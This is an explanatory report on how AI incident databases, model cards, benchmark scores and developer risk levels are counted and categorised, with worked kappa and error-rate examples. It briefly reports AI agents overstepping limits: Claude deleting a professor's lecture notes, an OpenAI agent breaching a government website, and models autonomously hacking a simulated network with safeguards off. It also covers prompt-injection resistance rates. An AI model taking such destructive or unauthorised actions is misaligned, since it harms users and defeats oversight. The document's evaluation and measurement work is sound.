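Public databases of AI incidents differ in which events they include, what they count as one entry and how they categorise entries, so a list of equivalent terms would not reconcile them. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828, while the OECD's monitor held about 19,027 incidents and hazards. Much of that gap probably comes from how the two collections work.

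### Four databases

Anyone can submit a news story or another public document to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Their working definition of an incident is any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). A separate class, "issues", covers harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

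AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them. Its scope is broader because it includes controversies. Its 2025 definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, requires a sudden public event that causes or could cause harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives an earlier version that does not mention harm.

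The OECD's monitor classifies events automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events. Language models label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label its articles one by one. The event's final label is the most common one among its articles, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

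The same document gives the output of this process as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure fits the totals better. The OECD's count was about 17,048 when its newest entry was from 16 September 2026, and it grew by 1,979 over the next 58 days, or about 34 a day. Some of these additions may be older events.

The fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and gathers none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how language models classify 1,600 of these incidents by cause, harm and severity. The total is undated, but the AI Incident Database reached it in about July 2026.

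| | What it admits | Who assigns the categories | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Mostly people, with some machine coding | An incident with one or more reports | Entry numbers up to 1828, November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | People | An incident or an issue | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, September 2024 |
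| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Language models | A cluster of news articles | About 19,027, November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Language models | An incident from that database | 1,600, about July 2026 |

Adding these totals together would count some incidents more than once. All of the MIT tracker's incidents are already in the AI Incident Database, and AIAAIC had submitted 25 of that database's incidents by May 2024.

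### What one entry stands for

Entries in the AI Incident Database vary widely in how much harm they cover. Incident 1824 concerns a Taiwanese scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incidents 1477 and 1478 are two Florida scams, each aimed at the owners of one missing dog. Incident 1828 combines three events in which AI agents under test at the firm Trajectory Labs interacted with the staff or website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Each choice makes sense on its own, but a count of entries gives the scam ring the same weight as a scam against one dog's owners.

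The AI Incident Database also attaches news reports to incidents. *Report 1301* shows 26 reports attached to Incident 72, a Facebook translation error. Counting these reports would measure press interest as much as harm.

When a database groups news articles into clusters, one record can cover several events. The OECD's *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025) covers several crashes. It also includes an article about Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which the model labelled "Complementary Information" because the article reported no harm. That label is not one of the three in the OECD's published method, so the categories in use have changed but the published description has not.

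The OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A record dated 10 November 2026 may be an example. It covers Australia's plan for an AI regulator, but the monitor's model labelled it an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. If the monitor already had a record of the breach, it now counts the breach twice.

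Other records from the same two days show the monitor's broad coverage. The model classified 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and a forecast of 800,000 lost jobs in Germany over 15 years as a hazard. It also classified the deletion of a law professor's lecture notes by Anthropic's Claude as an incident, even though the professor got them back. By that standard, the supplier's altered accounts in the invented case would be an incident despite the quick reversal.

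In some records, the label conflicts with the summary. The summary of a police warning in Hyderabad describes hackers using AI agents and "significant financial fraud", but the explanation beneath it classifies the event as a hazard because no actual harm had occurred.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

Booth (2026), in TIME, used the AI Incident Database to report that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. McGregor, the database's founder, has called it "the world's standard measure of AI harms". *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, but Atherton, the database's editor, warns against reading clusters among them as measures of how often harm occurs.

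Kosovo is Atherton's main example. Reports of manipulated election videos prompted a search through older local coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo as a result. The search preserved cases that the international press had missed. But on a chart by country, these entries would look like a sudden crisis in Kosovo, even though they came from a change in one editor's reading.

New entries can also concern old events. One in the same batch is dated 2020, so adding it changed that year's total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes a warning that past years' figures may change. Its title may also mislead readers, because "incidents and controversies" is AIAAIC's phrase but the data come from the AI Incident Database.

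Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted half of the AI Incident Database's entries by May 2024, and that most of the top news sources were American or British. Companies know more about their own failures than outsiders do, but McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a detailed written account of harm could become evidence against them in a lawsuit. The databases therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover.

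The OECD observes that AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is consistent with TIME's figure, because the number of incidents can rise while total AI coverage rises faster. Neither figure measures the rate of harm, because that would require knowing how much people use AI systems.

### Taxonomies of cause and taxonomies of harm

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies for categorising the incidents it records. According to its *List of taxonomies*, the people who contributed each taxonomy are responsible for it. The taxonomies mainly categorise incidents by their cause and the harm they did.

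**Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** deals with technical causes. A coder (the person or program that assigns the categories) records what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong with it. The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches the passage that supports it, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page. This keeps later users of the record from treating a guess as a fact.

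MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields: whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment.

The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as many violations of rights. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* tells users to customise the underlying framework for their own data, so two projects that cite CSET may use different definitions.

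MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven areas, such as misinformation or privacy and security, each divided into subdomains. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 23 subdomains, while MIT's own team now uses 24. Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with those about harm, but some of its categories describe causes. The largest subdomain on the database's page, with 253 incidents, is "lack of capability or robustness", which is a reason for failure and could lead to almost any harm.

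### One mistranslation, coded four ways

Incident 72 shows what each taxonomy leaves out. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photo from a building site on Facebook, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. According to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, Israeli police arrested him after using Facebook's automatic translation, which gave the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew.

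The GMF coding below comes from Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Each of the other three rows applies its own taxonomy's definitions to the same facts.

| Taxonomy | Coding | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: translation. Method: neural network, distributional learning. Failure: distributional bias, limited training data | The arrest, and the officers' reliance on the translation |
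| MIT causal | Cause: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: after deployment | That the system was a translator, why it failed and what harm followed |
| CSET harm | Harm occurred; one man's rights violated | Why the translation was wrong |
| MIT domain | Lack of capability or robustness | The arrest, and whether anyone suffered harm |

A Facebook engineer would find the GMF record most useful, because it points to training data that covered some forms of Arabic poorly, while a civil rights lawyer would need the CSET record. Neither record is enough on its own to reconstruct the whole event.

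When police hold someone for a few hours after a faulty AI translation, coders using MIT's causal taxonomy must choose one main cause. Entering "AI" leaves out the police, which is the most important omission, while entering "human" leaves out the faulty translation. Coders could also reasonably choose any of three domains, "false or misleading information", "overreliance and unsafe use" or "unequal performance across groups", because each describes part of what happened. Even the CSET record requires them to judge whether a few hours in custody count as an observable loss, and therefore a tangible harm.

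### Different samples behind the same database

Sidhu and colleagues note that no taxonomy has covered the whole AI Incident Database. In 2024, the CSET taxonomy covered 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents, and the GMF taxonomy covered 188. According to the database's page on the MIT taxonomies, language models had coded 988 incidents under them. Coverage also varies between entries. Incident 647, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a cyclist, has GMF and MIT codings but none from CSET.

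Competing categories make trends hard to read. In the first version of CSET's taxonomy, coders judged 4 of 100 incidents "deliberate or expected", as the AI Incident Database shows. Under MIT's taxonomy, models classified 416 of 988 (42%) as intentional, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* now gives about half. On a chart, these three figures would look like a sharp rise in intentional misuse. Such misuse may well have grown, since scams and deepfakes fill many recent entries, but the sample, the definition and the coders also changed.

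Categories can change within one project too. In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) reclassified every incident and replaced its 0–10 severity scale with one from 1 to 5, so a score of 5 went from the midpoint to the maximum. Reclassifying everything was right because it kept the new scores consistent with one another, but anyone who had saved the old scores could no longer compare them directly with the new ones.

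The tracker also estimates which EU AI Act risk class each incident would fall into. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, from an older run, puts 35% of incidents in the high-risk class, while the newer run puts 26% there. The Act's risk classes are the same in both runs, so the drop reflects new incidents, changes in how incidents were coded, or both.

### Entries that fail another database's definition

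In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) tested AIAAIC entries against other definitions and found several that seemed not to belong. They argue that no AI application caused the events in AIAAIC1724, about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, or AIAAIC1695, about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They also doubt that AIAAIC1561, a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, fits the OECD's definition of an incident.

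Agarwal and Nene's other paper adds AIAAIC1395, about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. They attribute this to the ethics of the papers' authors and the journals' screening, and conclude that the entry does not meet the OECD definition. Two more entries concern training data: OpenAI's use of YouTube videos for GPT-4 (AIAAIC1439) and Adobe's use of competitors' images (AIAAIC1449). Agarwal and Nene leave both undecided because how to classify them depends on the definition.

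The journal case is the most convincing because it is hard to say who was harmed. The copyright case is weaker because the OECD's 2024 definition covers the development of AI systems and breaches of intellectual property law, so proven infringement during training would qualify. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* quotes a different OECD wording that mentions human rights but not intellectual property, which may explain the doubt. A lawsuit is only an allegation, though, and the OECD definition requires harm.

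The smog case is also less clear-cut than it seems, because the OECD includes harm that AI leads to "indirectly". Its monitor recorded Norway's limits on new data centres as a hazard because of the electricity the centres might use. If possible power shortages count as a hazard, actual smog from powering a data centre could count as an incident. Agarwal and Nene's narrower reading is reasonable, but the OECD doesn't apply it in its monitor.

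AIAAIC never undertook to apply the OECD's definition, and readers can tell from its name that it covers controversies. Its entries would be difficult to convert for use in another database, because it has few fields in common with others. Agarwal and Nene found only six that it shares with the AI Incident Database: the entry's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC records countries and sectors, while the AI Incident Database records who was harmed.

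### Hard cases for editors

Paeth and colleagues describe four kinds of incident that cause trouble even when everyone accepts the definition.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, and authorities took many children into foster care. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm stopped. A database editor could also record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

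Other incidents recur. For example, a chatbot with millions of users can give thousands of them the same false answer. The editors proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and produce similar harm. This keeps the main count manageable, but a fault that affects thousands looks like a single event unless readers also see the number of variants.

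Harm to society can be hard to trace to particular victims. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, though no single viewer was clearly harmed. The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with others.

Some facts about incidents are missing, and a few cannot be recovered. In CSET's first set of 100 incidents, the people classifying them could not tell whether 44 had caused harm or only nearly done so. Mandatory reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues point out that a company's logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

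The editors plan to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but they would still classify near misses differently from the OECD. One example is Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Simple percentages can make coders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two officials each read the same 100 events and decide which ones are reportable:

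| | Second official: reportable | Second official: not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official: reportable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First official: not reportable | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 events. But someone who marked every event "not reportable" without reading it would still agree with the first official on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

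Observed agreement is 0.85. If each official kept the same overall rate but picked events at random, both would choose "reportable" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of events and "not reportable" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so chance agreement is 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the person who read nothing would score. These officials achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Their disagreement also affects the totals, since the first official counted a third more reportable events than the second.

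Kappa depends on how common each category is. If the officials had agreed that 42 events were reportable and 43 were not, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85% of events, but kappa would have been about 0.70. Comparing kappas from two databases can therefore mislead if serious incidents are rare in one and common in the other. A high kappa also doesn't show that the coders are right, because they could make the same mistakes.

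### How well people and language models agree

Few published figures show how consistently coders classify AI incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced variation among CSET's coders but did not eliminate it, and they give no kappa. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page presents one coder's work as a separate taxonomy, which might allow others to calculate kappa. The page's French version opens with a description of a different taxonomy, GMF.

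The best figures on how consistently reviewers classify incidents come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately coded 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The study measured their agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic for ordered scales that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.31 (usually considered "fair") for severity of harm and 0.56 ("moderate") for risk level under the EU AI Act.

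Eight language models then coded the same incidents. The study compared their answers with labels the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On the EU risk levels, four models scored below zero, meaning they did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five taxonomies in the study. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

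The result is encouraging for a task that people cannot keep up with by hand, but matching the reviewers is easier than it sounds, because the study compared reviewers with each other and models with the reviewers' agreed labels. Suppose two reviewers agree on six out of 10 incidents and settle the other four by each giving way on two. Each reviewer then matches the agreed labels on eight. A model that matched six would equal the reviewers' agreement with each other but do worse than either reviewer.

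The sample also had only 10 incidents, so for taxonomies with one label per incident, a single changed answer moves the agreement rate by 10 percentage points. The team refined the instructions on the same incidents that it used to test them, so the improvement may not carry over to others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges these limits and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

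### Several taxonomies or one comparable count

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and Incident 72 supports that assumption. Pittaras and McGregor also treat disagreement as useful information, since coders tend to disagree most about incidents whose causes are unclear. A database that kept only the final label would not show where coders had disagreed.

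To judge whether a law has reduced harm, regulators need incident counts that are comparable from year to year. Using several taxonomies does not prevent comparison over time, because each can produce its own series. Disagreement between coders who use the same taxonomy is a greater threat. If two trained coders have an agreement score of only 0.31 on severity, a modest rise in "severe" incidents could come from a change of staff or a new model.

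On balance, the case for several taxonomies is strong, but it does not extend to having different rules for admitting and counting events. Those rules determine the total before anyone chooses a category, and a reader who sees only the total cannot adjust for them. A database could keep its own scope and still mark which entries meet the OECD definition, so that others could count that subset. It could also have two people code a random sample each year, publish their kappa, and recode part of an earlier year whenever the model or the instructions change.

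Until databases do this, they are better for finding cases than for estimating rates. An engineer who wants earlier examples of translation errors can use Incident 72 without knowing what share of all errors it represents. McGregor suggests that governments that start by collecting only security incidents explicitly label the data "AI security-incident data".

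## Model cards, test scores and risk levels as they reach deployers

Public incident databases cover what has already gone wrong, so a hospital or bank choosing a model usually has to judge its risks from what the developer publishes: a model card, test scores and sometimes a risk level. Each of these condenses many test runs into a few words or figures, and readers often lose sight of the test conditions.

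### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model, explaining what it was for, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down the errors by age and gender. Many models at the time had a single task, so a page or two could cover the uses that mattered.

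Language models have many uses, and their behaviour depends on the product around them. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine that "can't go anywhere" without the rest of the car. A system card should describe the whole system, including the interface, the connected tools and data, and the filters and monitoring.

Developers don't use the labels "model card" and "system card" consistently. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what they show. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with a new model, and much of it reports safety test results. Google mostly publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, and Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent "Transparency Notes". A hospital that asked each supplier for "the system card" could receive very different documents, or be told that none exists.

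Many results in a system card also describe the model without the safeguards of the finished product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, and its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in the live product. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. The card explains these conditions in the text around the results. A buyer who copied only the figures into a single spreadsheet would be comparing results obtained with and without safeguards.

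Cards can change after publication too. OpenAI published this one on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's scores on HealthBench on 22 September. It had misconfigured the test, which measures how well models answer health questions. A hospital that saved the card before the correction still has the wrong figures for the test it probably cares about most. The card's change log records the correction, but this only helps customers who check the card again.

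OpenAI also warns against comparing the new scores with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test questions change. The new card's figures for older models may differ from those published at launch, since the new figures may come from later versions of those models. A buyer who wants to know whether the new model is safer than the old one should therefore use the comparison in the newest card.

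### What three audits found

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and licence information appeared under eight. Anyone listing equivalent names would have to check the list carefully, because a program that compares spelling could match "intended use" with "out-of-scope use", which means the opposite.

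They then scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each item, a program searched the web, three language models labelled the results "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label counted. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Deceptive behaviour was one of the largest gaps. Each model could earn four points on that item, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

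Mamirov and colleagues call these scores "compliance", and they used the EU AI Act's documentation requirements as one of their baselines. The scores measure how much detail a developer discloses, so a developer that described alarming test results thoroughly would score better than one that gave a vague account of good ones. A buyer could easily misread 80% as a measure of the model's safety or of how far it complies with the law.

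*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers say about risk in 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had a section related to risk, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the template's request for details. In total, 9,668 cards, about 2% of those collected, had a risk section with real content.

They compared the risks on these cards with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, using a language model to sort both into the same seven categories. The five largest differ as follows:

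| Category | Share of risks that developers list | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

A deployer that planned only for the risks listed on model cards would be poorly prepared for fraud and deepfakes. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a video model. A fraud investigator might see the danger immediately, but other readers would have to work out for themselves what someone could do with the faces.

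The two columns count different things, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The developers' column includes duplicates, so a risk section copied onto a thousand cards counts a thousand times. The other column depends on what journalists report, and fraud is more newsworthy than a model that performs poorly on long texts. Many of the incidents probably also involve commercial products whose makers never published a card on Hugging Face. But malicious use is more than five times as common among recorded harms as on the cards, and these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

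In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined test scores instead of risk sections. They gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They also built a website that displays each result with warnings about missing information.

The researchers checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits of the test were always missing. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders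 supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

Some of these gaps may come from how the results were gathered, since many were taken from public leaderboards or converted files. A developer may have reported the temperature setting in a PDF that was not included in the collection. Developers would then be less secretive than the gaps suggest, but a hospital consulting the same leaderboards still wouldn't find the setting there.

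Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, which leaves roughly 900 pairs with more than one source. Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different sources differed by more than their 5% threshold in 7.2% of these pairs, and in 51.9% of the 181 cases where separate organisations had measured the same thing in the same way. A journalist could quote either figure accurately, but the two would leave readers with opposite impressions. The higher figure is the better guide to how often independent testers disagree, although it rests on few cases.

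### A score without its setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out. The model takes the test through a setup, which is the software that shows it each task, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures from the test's publisher, ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

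Reporting scores without the test setup can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A buyer who compared that with the 100% OpenAI's model scored on an adapted setup would put OpenAI's model well ahead, but on the standard setup it is 8.7 points behind. The standard setup is fairer for comparing the two models, while the adapted one better indicates what a skilled team could get out of OpenAI's. A hospital that builds its own setup can't assume it will get either score.

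Sometimes a short name hides which test produced a score. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH". They traced the figure to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They propose that every score be reported with the family of tests, the collection it appears in, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule.

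The unit behind a percentage matters as well. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. This is an average per query. If an attacker could try 100 times, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

With 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. These figures are not forecasts for a hospital, because real attempts are not independent and most attackers are weaker than the automated one that OpenAI trained for this test. But they show why a 99.79% score is not enough to judge whether a determined attacker would get through. In the same card, OpenAI uses a stricter count for one of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it holds out against every attempt.

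### Three error rates from one test

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", based on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The rate is the percentage of times a model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

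Many readers would take this to mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Suppose a model faces 200 questions, answers 100 correctly, guesses wrongly on 59 and declines to answer 41. Its wrong guesses can then be divided by three different totals:

- questions it did not get right: 59 / (59 + 41) = 59%
- all questions: 59 / 200 = 29.5%
- answers it gave: 59 / (100 + 59) = 37%

Only the first is the hallucination rate. Two more invented models show how much the choice matters:

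| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 29.5% | 37% |
| Model B | 180 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Model C | 20 | 9 | 171 | 5% | 4.5% | 31% |

Model B has the worst hallucination rate, but its answers are by far the most reliable because it has so much information that it rarely has to guess. Nearly a third of Model C's answers are wrong, even though it has the best hallucination rate. A nurse who acts on whatever answer appears on the screen would be safest with Model B.

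Artificial Analysis has a good reason for its choice, because someone training a model to admit ignorance needs to measure that willingness separately from how much the model knows. But readers who see "hallucination rate" without the definition may think it means the share of answers that are false. Publishing the three counts would fix this, since readers could then calculate whichever rate they needed. They would still have to remember that test questions may be much harder than the ones a hospital's staff would ask.

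### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

Developers also publish risk levels, which have less to do with everyday errors than with the possibility of severe harm. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical, and defines them in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

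- find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

A month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) restated this definition in plain language for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It replaced "critical systems" with "well-protected systems", which could include an online shop. It also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for a person to guide some of them. It dropped the severity levels and the second way of qualifying, and added the phrase "with the right tools and access". The plain version is much easier to read, and a customer is more likely to see it than the original definition. But a customer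 who used it to judge another company's model would be applying a lower standard than OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's confidence in the rating also changed over four weeks. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the model "may have reached" the threshold. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met it. "Cannot rule out" described the state of the evidence and did not establish that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI sensibly began tightening its controls at that earlier stage, so the extra security alone did not show that a model was Critical.

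OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. A Critical rating does not prevent release, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely than any earlier model of similar ability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's April 2025 version, the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. By August 2026, well over a year later, its response included isolated test environments, limits on network access, model encryption, constant monitoring and a pause on any internal work that did not meet the new rules.

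The risk level describes what the model can do, without accounting for safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers cyber capabilities and safeguards under separate headings. Separating the two is useful because safeguards can fail, and a rating that included them would hide how much depends on them. But the rating is easy to misread in a hospital, where "critical" describes a patient in immediate danger. The compliance officer might enter "Cyber risk: critical" and reject the product, or enter "low" on the assumption that OpenAI would not sell a dangerous model, but the rating supports neither entry.

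The officer has two separate risks to consider. The first is that someone could misuse the hospital's access to the model, or the model could misbehave there. OpenAI's safeguards are highly relevant in either case. The second is that criminals could use a similarly capable model to attack the hospital, whether or not the hospital buys anything from OpenAI.

OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises for the public how the company meets the EU's Code of Practice and partly overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*. An EU official and a hospital's IT department could therefore both refer to "OpenAI's framework" and mean different documents. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so a record that uses the term "Critical" should cite the version that defines it.

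### The same risk at other developers

Other companies divide risk into levels differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of this industry group has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and acknowledges that thresholds are hard to set and test. Companies keep revising these frameworks, so the following table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

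| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Critical (above High) | No formal cyber level | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Trigger | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or running new attacks, on hardened targets | None; the policy lists cyber operations as a capability to investigate | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected severe harm |
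| What follows | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Testing, and considering steps such as tiered access | A reviewed case that the model is safe enough for general release, and tighter security |
| Are safeguards counted? | No | Not applicable | No; the level assumes that there are none |

OpenAI's trigger was what a model could do by itself, while Google DeepMind's was how much it would add to the harm people could do. A model that made thousands of mediocre criminals slightly more capable might reach Google DeepMind's level without coming near OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic had no formal level, but that did not mean its models posed no cyber risk. A buyer who filled in a "cyber risk level" column for all three would have one company's highest rating, a blank and a "1", and could easily rank them wrongly.

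Each company has reason to keep its own risk level, which it designed to trigger its own procedures. Nobody yet knows which threshold best predicts harm, so forcing all the companies to adopt one definition now could make a poor one the standard. But each company could state which parts of the other companies' definitions its model also meets, so that buyers don't have to guess.

### An outside test of a developer's term

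The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier networks had a weak path for models to find, but nobody deliberately put one in this network.

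GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold.

The test conditions affect how widely this conclusion applies. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, with the cyber safeguards switched off. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

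The test matches some parts of OpenAI's definition better than others:

| OpenAI's wording | The institute's test |
|---|---|
| "Many" systems | One network |
| "Real-world" | Simulated |
| "Hardened" | Yes, following many recommended defences, but with a setup error and nobody defending it |
| Without human intervention | Yes |
| New strategies, carried out from start to finish | Largely; the models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools |

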